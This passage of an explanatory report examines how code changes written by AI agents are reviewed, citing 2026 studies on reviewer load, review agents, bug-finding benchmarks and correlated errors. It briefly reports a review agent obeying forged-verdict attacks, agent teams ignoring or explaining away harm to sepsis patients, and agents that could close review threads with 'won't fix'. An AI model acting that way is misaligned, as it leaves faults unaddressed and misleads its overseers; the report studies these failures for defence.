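Teams that sort changes by risk usually look at the changed lines, which show little about what else happened during the run. They would also need to rate each automation by who can write the text it reads and what it can access. An automation that reads customers' messages and holds the payment provider's key is high risk even if it only corrects spelling. Attackers can also target the agent that approves changes. GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a verdict, and Nakibly and Babo argue that a model's verdict alone should never open a security gate. The shop could apply this by requiring a person's approval for any change that began with a stranger's text, however small.

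Teams that rely on tests and review agents need these limits most, because tests of the finished product don't show what the agent sent elsewhere while writing it. Firewalls and preapproved outputs work automatically while the agent runs, when no reviewer is present. When GitHub introduced agentic workflows in February, it combined these limits with human approval, saying that the workflows' pull requests would never merge automatically and that people must always approve them. A team that drops that approval needs another way to find code planted by an attacker, since tests that cover only the features the team asked for are unlikely to find it.

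## Whether people catch errors when the queue is long

Human review keeps a fault out of the product only if the reviewer notices it, and reviewers are tempted to skim when the queue is long. Several studies from 2026 measure how often people review in these conditions and how long they take. Very few measure how many errors people catch, though that matters more to the dispute over who should check the work.

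### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what followed, using 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers opened between January 2024 and April 2026. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without spending limits, and the researchers could see from the tools' logs who used them and when.

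The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer first used AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. If a new user's output rose 30% while those colleagues' output rose 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be an increase of about 18% (1.3 / 1.1 = 1.18). Simply comparing AI users with everyone else would have been misleading because early users already opened far more pull requests than their colleagues.

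Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. The researchers' main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times what it would have been without it. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about how much, and one alternative method gave a result too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Developers also chose when to start, so anyone who decided to work harder in the same month would make AI look more effective than it was. But developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

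The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, partly because more developers were opening them. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review, and they were longer.

The before-and-after comparison covers writing code. For reviewing, the researchers had only the company-wide trend, so they did not estimate how much of it AI caused. The results also apply less directly to unattended runs, because most of the work came from developers using tools themselves and the company's own agents arrived only near the end.

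### Where the extra pull requests went

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at roughly half. Over the same period, the share that review agents covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

Because the total was growing, it helps to turn these shares into numbers. The table assumes that 100 pull requests in the early period became 310 later:

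| What people did | Out of 100 before | Out of 310 later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, so they had kept reviewing. But 184 of the 210 additional pull requests got either an approval without comments or no human review. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

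Reviews also took longer. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of corrections, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra repairs. The labelled changes may still have been harder, which would slow them down.

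Across the company, the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished peaked near 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that a person commented on, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall time fell because a smaller share of changes went through this slower human review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead.

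Engineers who want a person to read every change can fairly cite this company as a warning, but their rule would also have limited its output. If each reviewer had kept the old workload, the company could have handled about 1.5 times its earlier volume, roughly half of what it produced. Engineers who would sort changes by risk need to know whether the 99 unreviewed changes were the safe ones, which the study doesn't report.

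### What a steady revert rate can hide

Reverts rose more slowly than pull requests. By April 2026, reverts per developer had risen about 1.4 times and pull requests of all kinds 1.8 times, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the total. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days, developers who had merged an AI-written change were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than those who had merged other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

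This is the best evidence in the study for relying on tests and review agents. A third of the changes went without human review, and nothing obvious broke. However, the share of merged changes that contain a fault depends on two things:

merged faults = faults in the proposed code × share of those faults that the checks miss

Very different histories can produce the same result, as these invented figures show:

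| Situation | Proposed changes with a fault | Faults caught before merging | Merged changes with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 2% | Half | 1% |
| Agents write better code, and nobody catches anything | 1% | None | 1% |
| Agents write worse code, and review agents catch more | 4% | Three quarters | 1% |

The company moved most of its reviewing to agents while the models were improving, so its revert rate can't show whether its people caught more or fewer errors than before.

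Reverts also leave out faults that nobody notices, such as a shop's discount that is a penny wrong on each order. And when an agent can write a repair in minutes, an engineer may prefer a new fix to a revert, which would lower the revert rate even if the number of faults stayed the same. Bug fixes per developer did grow 2.6 times, faster than any other kind of work, but He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes dealt with old faults or new ones from AI-written code. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

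### Who reviews agents' code in public

Researchers can study many more projects in public repositories, but with much less information about each. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The pull requests date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), which uses the same collection.

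About 61% had no recorded review. Another 23% were reviewed only by agents, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Agents wrote 72% of the 39,122 review comments. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, rather than judgments of the code.

Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories, and a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's. The 61% figure therefore doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. Many projects apparently record little human review of anyone's code. Among reviewed pull requests, though, those by people were about three times as likely to have only human reviewers.

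Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, used part of the same collection and got a seemingly opposite result. They studied 25,264 agent pull requests from 2,361 repositories, from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed and worked on the change. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the agent's code without editing it.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. Duma and colleagues looked for comments, while Raida and Hou also counted people who added commits, merged the pull request or closed it. So a developer who merges an agent's change without commenting, whether or not they read it, appears as a participant in the second study but leaves no review in the first.

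Pull requests merged about as often when one person handled them (81.2%) as when several did (80.3%), Raida reports in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. Merge rates are a weak measure of whether reviewers catch errors, because reviewers who find a fault usually ask for a correction, and the change then merges anyway. The work also differed, with single reviewers handling mostly new features and groups handling mostly fixes. The data don't cover later reverts or repairs.

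More recent figures from Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that agents' changes get less independent scrutiny. Averaged across projects, 4.6% of agents' pull requests had one reviewer other than the author, against 18.7% of people's. Several people took part in 20.8% of agents' pull requests and 29.3% of people's. A project that relies on developers to check the work of agents they prompted would have to assign someone to check each event-triggered run.

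### More code for each comment

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) tracked pull request reviews into June 2026 in public repositories of 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025. A pull request counted as reviewed if someone other than its author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

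This rate hardly moved for most pull requests. Among those with no detectable use of AI, it was about 77% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. Pull requests with signs of AI use usually had a lower rate, by a median of 8 points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of regular contributors. Detection also misses a lot of AI use because many tools leave no mark on the code, so some of the pull requests counted as human contain AI's work too.

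The exception was 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. These accounts are probably the closest match in the data to a team's automations. But the researchers chose them by volume alone and did not look at what they submitted, some of which may be routine work that needs little review. In the repositories that were active in every period, the review rate fell less, to around 40%.

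Comments became much sparser. In early 2024 reviewers wrote about 4 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026 this was down to 1.8, or 1.4 where there were signs of AI use. Leaving out the high-volume accounts, the monthly figures imply about 19,600 comments on 5 million reviewed lines in March 2024, and about 36,600 comments on 21 million lines in June 2026. People were writing nearly twice as many comments, but they had four times as much code to cover. (The study also included more repositories by then.)

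Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of falling attention, which is plausible. Other possible explanations are that agents write longer code for the same job, or that review agents now make the small remarks people used to make. The count also includes generated files, which few people would comment on.

### Reviews that leave no record, and records without a review

Duma and colleagues warn that a missing record does not mean that nobody looked, since a maintainer may read a change without commenting.

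Merge times offer an unclear hint about how carefully people review agents' work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java repositories, most of them small. The median time to merge was 0.6 hours (36 minutes) for pull requests with an agent's help and 9.7 hours for the others, although the agents' changes were larger. Thirty-six minutes is enough to read a median change of 93 lines, but developers who merge their own agent's work after a glance could also produce such short times. AI-written changes took longer to merge than others at He and colleagues' company, where the author usually had to wait for a colleague.

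Records can also overstate how much people review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) is a case study of a financial technology startup whose agents act through people's accounts. If an agent can use an engineer's account, the engineer's name on an approval doesn't prove that the engineer gave it. A team that wants to measure its reviewing should therefore give agents separate accounts first.

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that directly test whether people at AI companies understand their work. An independent examiner picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Nobody has yet tried this at a leading AI company. The audits would fit the argument that teams must understand their own code, but people can understand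 a change well and still miss a fault in it.

### Experiments with known defects

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch only if they know where the errors are, usually because they planted them. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four short pieces of code in October and November 2025. Three of the pieces contained two to four planted bugs. But the experiment tested whether labels bias reviewers, so its main results are ratings of the code and its author, and the paper doesn't report what share of the bugs reviewers found.

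Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. More than half of these engineers reviewed code at least daily in their jobs, and they had only four pieces of code to read. They may have cared less about this code than about their own product.

The label for AI use had no detectable effect on the ratings, but engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it came from a principal engineer than when it came from a junior one. This could matter for unattended runs, because some products open pull requests under the account of whoever set up the automation. A reviewer might then trust an agent's change because it appears under the name of a senior colleague who has never seen it.

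*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes another controlled study, one closer to this question. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but not more serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews shifted their attention. That is discouraging for a company where review agents comment on 84% of changes and people are supposed to catch what the agents miss. A team that sorts changes by risk could ask reviewers of high-risk changes to read the code before the agent's comments.

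*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites older studies in which 54% of reviews failed to detect bugs. This does not mean that reviewers miss 54% of bugs, since a review of sound code has no bugs to detect. How often reviewers miss bugs must also depend on the kind of bug. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said of a race condition, "In three minutes, you're never going to find that." A race condition is a fault that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular way, such as when two customers use the last discount code at the same moment.

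No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report what share of known defects people find in agents' code, or how that share changes as the queue grows. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still listed reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to trust automated output too much as subjects for controlled studies. For the effect of time pressure, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relies on an experiment in pathology. The closest measurement comes from Anthropic's test of permission prompts, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Judging a one-line command is different from reading a code change, but reviewers might also catch fewer problems as they work through a long queue.

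### How much depends on the missing number

This gap matters for the shop described earlier. Reading a change to its payment code takes 20 minutes and saves 48 on average if the reader catches half of the faults. If the reader catches only 20%, reading saves 19 minutes, slightly less than it takes. The reader has to catch about 21% to break even.

Sorting changes by risk therefore works only if reviewers stay well above that level on the changes they do read. Faults in ordinary changes do less harm, so requiring people to read all of them is worthwhile only if reviewers catch a much larger share of faults, or if the team also values the understanding that reading brings. Monperrus argues that reading gives no real assurance, which would be nearly true if a reviewer caught 5% of faults but false if they caught half.

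A company could measure its own catch rate by planting known faults in ordinary pull requests and blocking those pull requests from merging. To tell a catch rate of 50% on quiet days from 35% on busy ones, it would need about 170 planted faults for each kind of day, which is feasible only where people review thousands of changes. The shop could plant one a week. After a year it would know its overall rate to within about 14 points, enough to tell whether its reviewers catch closer to 50% or 20% of faults. It should tell reviewers about the test, since secret tests would damage trust, but they will then probably read more carefully than usual, making the measured rate too high.

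## Whether agents can check other agents' work

Researchers know little about how many errors human reviewers catch, but they can test a review agent on a thousand known bugs because it doesn't get tired. Several groups ran tests of this kind in 2026. The results give a team some idea of how much checking it can leave to agents, as long as the review agents don't tend to miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the code.

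### Cloudflare's review system

Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, first asked a single model to find bugs in the changed lines. The model gave vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that didn't exist. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes its replacement, in which several agents with narrow jobs examine each merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request).

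When an engineer opens a merge request, a program sorts it mainly by size. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets one general reviewer. A change of more than 100 lines, or one that touches security-related files, gets up to seven specialists. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, release management, Cloudflare's engineering rules, and whether the project's instructions for coding agents are up to date.

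Each specialist works in its own session and can search the rest of the code. Its prompt lists what to look for and what to ignore. For example, the security reviewer must leave out theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers the list of things to ignore the most valuable part of the prompt, because engineers soon stop reading reviews that raise many speculative warnings. The specialist labels each finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion.

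A coordinator, usually running on a more capable model, then merges duplicates and drops findings that it considers speculative or wrong. If it isn't sure, it reads the source code. It posts a single comment and makes a decision:

| Findings that remain | Decision |
|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Suggestions, or some warnings with no risk to the live service | Approve with comments |
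| Several warnings that together suggest a risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| Anything critical, or a risk to the live service | Block the merge |

A human reviewer can force an approval by commenting "break glass", for instance to ship an urgent fix.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's review system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average review cost $1.19. Each merge request had 2.7 reviews on average, because the system runs again after new edits, so checking one cost about $3.25. The reviews produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare classified most of these by severity, and of those, about 5% were critical, 40% were warnings and 55% were suggestions.

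Engineers used the "break glass" override 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare is proudest of this figure, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because engineers mostly need the override when the system blocks a change. The share of blocked changes that they overrode must therefore be higher than 0.6%. Cloudflare does not report that share, how many findings were correct, or how many bugs got through. It wrote in April that the system did not replace human review, "at least not yet". The agents struggled to judge whether a change suited the design of the whole system, whether it would break other systems, and whether it contained subtle timing bugs.

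Because the system sorts mainly by size, the shop's one-line change to `keep_expired_codes_days` would probably get the cheapest review.

Cloudflare's system treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix". This makes sense when an engineer takes responsibility for the decision, but an agent that answers review comments could write the same words. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes in general between closing a comment thread and fixing the problem. A team that counts closed threads as fixed bugs will overestimate how well its review agents work.

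### How many real bugs review agents find

The most informative test is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers pointed out half of the bugs before the merge. People reported the other half after it, and the researchers traced each of these to the change that introduced it, using the project's edit history.

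The researchers gave each agent the code as it stood at the time, along with the change and its description, without mentioning that there was a bug. The agent listed its findings in order of severity. Three language models then voted on whether any of the top five findings matched the known bug.

| Model behind the review agent | Found, of bugs people caught before the merge | Found, of bugs people caught after the merge | Average |
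|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten models, found nearly two thirds of the bugs that the original review missed, at about $3 per change. Opus 4.6 was the state of the art five months earlier, so these figures may already understate what agents can do.

The researchers add that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure is weak evidence of people's skill. Half of the bugs are in the test because human reviewers caught them, so people score 50% automatically. The agent catches 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points.

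Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 similar tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. The bug in the shop's retention setting isn't visible in the changed lines either, because nothing in the edit shows that staff need the old codes to calculate refunds.

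The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so the agents seldom failed because they looked in the wrong place. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in about 8%. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and found a few bugs that way. In one case it installed the development tools and built a small test to prove that a file was missing from the finished program.

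These results affect whether a person should still read a risky change after an agent has checked it. Under the earlier assumptions, reading a change to the shop's payment code takes 20 minutes and saves 48 minutes on average. If a review agent first removes 72% of the faults, reading saves only 48 × 0.28 = 13 minutes, less than the 20 it takes. But if the agent removes only half of the faults, as it might on private code, reading saves 24 minutes and is still worthwhile.

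The case for ending human review depends heavily on how well agents do on a team's own code, which a public benchmark can't measure. People may also catch some problems that agents miss, since human reviewers in this study were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs.

### Comments that are wrong

Researchers have better measurements of the bugs that review tools miss than of the wrong comments they make. The clearest figure on wrong comments comes from *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), in which experts judged 150 comments by review tools and found that 60.7% identified a real issue. Most of the paper's researchers work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for Greptile and Augment, which make tools that it ranks.

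The benchmark tracks what developers do with the tools' suggestions on GitHub. In spring 2026, developers acted on 75.5% of cubic's suggestions, the highest share. CodeRabbit's comments covered 49.9% of the issues that developers went on to fix, also the highest share. A combined score for all tools was nearly 28 points lower on changes of 1,000 or more lines than on changes of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because the tools missed more issues. The rankings exclude pull requests opened by bot accounts, so they provide little evidence about agents that check other agents' work.

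A tool can also make sensible comments and still miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the software company Nutanix, tested review agents on 174 known bugs from Python projects. The language models that scored the results rated 78% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the bugs. The best agents, which ran on older models, found about a third. A team that picks a review agent because its comments read well could easily make a bad choice.

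Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Among those who answered the questions on AI review, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said that the comments were inaccurate at least that often. One interviewee described comments that made no sense but looked plausible, which led people to change the code and introduce problems.

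Even so, 78% thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse. After relying on AI, 46% often worried that their own review was insufficient. Developers who used AI for review found it, if anything, slightly harder to keep up with the volume of changes, perhaps because a long queue leads people to try AI. Many of them recommended running several review agents or passes on one change, though some interviewees noticed that the agents sometimes caught the same issues.

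### Faults that the author and the checker both overlook

Agents that catch the same issues may also miss the same ones. The larger shop has 200 runs a day, 6 of them faulty. If a second agent checks every run and misses 20% of the faults, and its misses are unrelated to the first agent's mistakes, an average of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 faults get through each day.

Now suppose that three of the six faults are ones that both agents would overlook. All three get through, along with 20% of the others, which makes 3 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.6. Adding more checkers of the same kind barely helps:

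| Checkers | Faults that get through if misses are independent | Faults that get through if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.02 |

The shop might not notice this when it tests the checker. If an engineer plants ordinary human mistakes, the checker will miss 20% of them, and the shop will expect 1.2 faults a day. The same problem could affect Claude Opus 5's figure of 71.9%. The changes in that test date from 2015 to 2026, so people presumably wrote many of them, and agents may be worse at finding bugs that agents wrote.

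Some shared blind spots come from missing information, so using a different model as the checker would not remove them. A checker that reads one of the tests that locked in the shop's rounding bug will see that the test and the code agree. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer without a separate specification can only compare the code with itself.

The author's explanation can also mislead the checker. In one of the Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft tasks, a change to the browser-testing tool Selenium contained a faulty condition. A comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do, and every model accepted it.

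### A fresh session or a different model

Other blind spots might come from a model's training, in which case review by a different model could help. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 116 programming problems in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code, and it returned a final version. The researchers then ran hidden tests on that version to see whether it worked.

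| Author of the drafts | Drafts that failed | Claude as reviewer | GPT-5.5 as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | Repaired 3, broke 3 | Repaired 3, broke 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | Repaired 26, broke 5 | Repaired 21, broke 6 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can find many of its own mistakes, though some of these repairs may have been luck on a second attempt. Claude did somewhat better on the same drafts. On Claude's ten failures, GPT-5.5 repaired no more than Claude did, and it broke 13 working solutions. The reviewer's strength seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the author. However, these were short puzzles with complete problem statements, so the reviewer never had to guess what the author was supposed to build.

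Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude did not review the work significantly better in a fresh session than in the session that produced it. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than Claude in a fresh session either, but the two models found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how often a model overlooks its own mistakes.

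Mixing models did not help much in the Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft test. When GPT-5.6 Sol combined three of its own independent reviews, it found 53.6% of the bugs that people had caught after the merge, up from 49.0% with a single review. Combined reviews from three different models found 52.8%. Both methods cost more than three times as much as one review.

Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so the overlap may grow as models improve. According to Song, when two models both got a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

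Monperrus concedes that an agent may miss the kind of flaw it tends to write, and suggests requiring several agents based on different models to agree before a change merges. This helps when at least one of them notices the fault. Human reviewers are not automatically independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams working separately make correlated mistakes, and argues that a team has to measure independence. The shop could collect faulty changes that its agents wrote and that reached customers, then count how many each possible checker flags, including an engineer who has not seen them before.

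### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Dividing work between agents can leave gaps even when each agent does its own part well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on two software tasks. In one, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents gave up. In each team, one agent managed the project and the other eight each wrote part of the program.

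Programs written by teams of agents missed more sepsis patients than programs written by a single agent. The share of cases caught fell by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, by about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and by 5 or less with the two other models. In the second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How capable a model is, or how well it behaves alone, therefore doesn't predict the problem.

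The researchers had a language model read the transcripts to find out why. On the sepsis task, teams using Mythos Preview tested the finished program less often, discovered the harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it once they had. Across the models, differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. Agents tended to stay within their assigned part and ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility in people.

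Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. Telling every agent that it was responsible didn't help either. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models on the sepsis task, but not consistently. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked for three of the five models. A written safety specification from the manager helped a little, apparently by making each agent more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

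The study used only Claude models, and some of the researchers work for Anthropic. Its tasks also forced a choice between safety and cost, so the size of the gap may differ for ordinary bug fixes. But review systems also divide the work. In a system like Cloudflare's, the 03:00 fix could pass the security, performance and documentation reviewers because each found nothing wrong in its own area. None of them would clearly be responsible for asking whether a customer should lose a discount without warning.

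The shop could make one agent responsible for the whole purchase. That agent would place a test order for every change and could block the merge or repair the code, with another agent checking its repairs. Someone who knows the business could also write a short list of rules, such as "tell customers before charging more than the basket showed", so that every checker could compare the code with something other than itself.

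## Whether more agent code becomes more working software

A careful reader or a review agent can tell a team whether one change is sound, but the team also wants to know whether all the changes together give customers more working software. Agents write code, some of it is merged and released, people use it, and some of it fails. Economists and software companies measured parts of this process in 2026, and most found that the gain from agents shrinks between writing code and releasing it.

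### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the broadest measurements. It combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on which developers used which AI tools. It covers autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assignment alone.

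The researchers compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Current developers who appear not to use AI would have been a poor comparison, because many of them use it privately. With the earlier group, however, anything else that changed on GitHub during the year could look like an effect of AI, so the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. They also confirmed that the two groups had followed similar trends before the adoption.

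The version from May 2026 covers more than 100,000 developers. For those who had adopted all three kinds of tool, it gives these increases:

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

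A newer version covers more than 500,000 developers. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), it raises the estimate for commits from 2.8 to 3.4 times and for projects from 1.5 to 1.8 times, but leaves releases at 1.3 times.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output. A release is a packaged version of a product with a version number and a list of changes. A project that publishes one every month can put twice as much into each and show no increase, and a team that deploys every merge may never publish one. The true gain in finished software could therefore be larger than 30%.

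Demirer and colleagues also studied new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose on most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether these apps were worse or people hadn't found them yet. They had no data on software that companies build for their own use, which many coding agents work on.

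### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing. How much the extra code helps depends on how well it can replace human effort at the next stage.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two inputs work like the wheels and frame of a bicycle, and extra wheels are useless without extra frames. Below 1, an unlimited supply of one input raises output only up to a ceiling. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25, which is close to the bicycle case.

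A simplified version of one stage shows what 0.25 implies. Suppose that code and effort both start at 1 and count equally. The standard formula is then

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) / 0.25.

| Code | People's effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

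The equal weights are invented, so the exact ceiling means little, but the pattern holds for any weights. The first doubling of code raises output somewhat, and further code adds hardly any. After that, output grows only if people put in more effort or the stage needs less human effort.

In this model, a trigger adds more code and pull requests at a stage that already has plenty. This supports letting agents approve routine changes, because review limits output. It doesn't show how much review a team can safely drop, since the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

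A person started most of the agents in these data. The closest to event-triggered agents are Codex and GitHub's Copilot agent, which take a task from a developer and work alone. In the May version, adding agents of this kind raised the increase in commits from about 140% to 180%.

### Reviewers send more work back

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied companies rather than public projects. Pipeline Mag reports that they followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, using about 300 million events recorded by Jellyfish, a company that measures engineering work. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so the economists could compare firms that had adopted them with firms that had not yet done so.

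After adoption, firms wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. They also resolved slightly more Jira issues and epics (large pieces of work made up of many issues), but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, but a real gain of 5% or 8% would fit the data and be valuable to a large company. Firms don't seem to have been finishing bigger tasks instead, because UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that task size and complexity did not change.

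The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Comments per pull request rose 35%. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer asked for changes rose from about 13% to 25%, although pull requests had not become longer.

One possible cause is volume. The share of employees who review code grew by 14% while pull requests grew by 23%, so each reviewer had roughly 8% more of them. By the queue formula used earlier, that is enough to lengthen reviews by half if reviewers were already busy about 80% of the time. Volume could therefore explain the delay, but it can't easily explain the comments and requests, since reviewers with less time for each change would be expected to write fewer comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people did comment on a shrinking share of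 pull requests.

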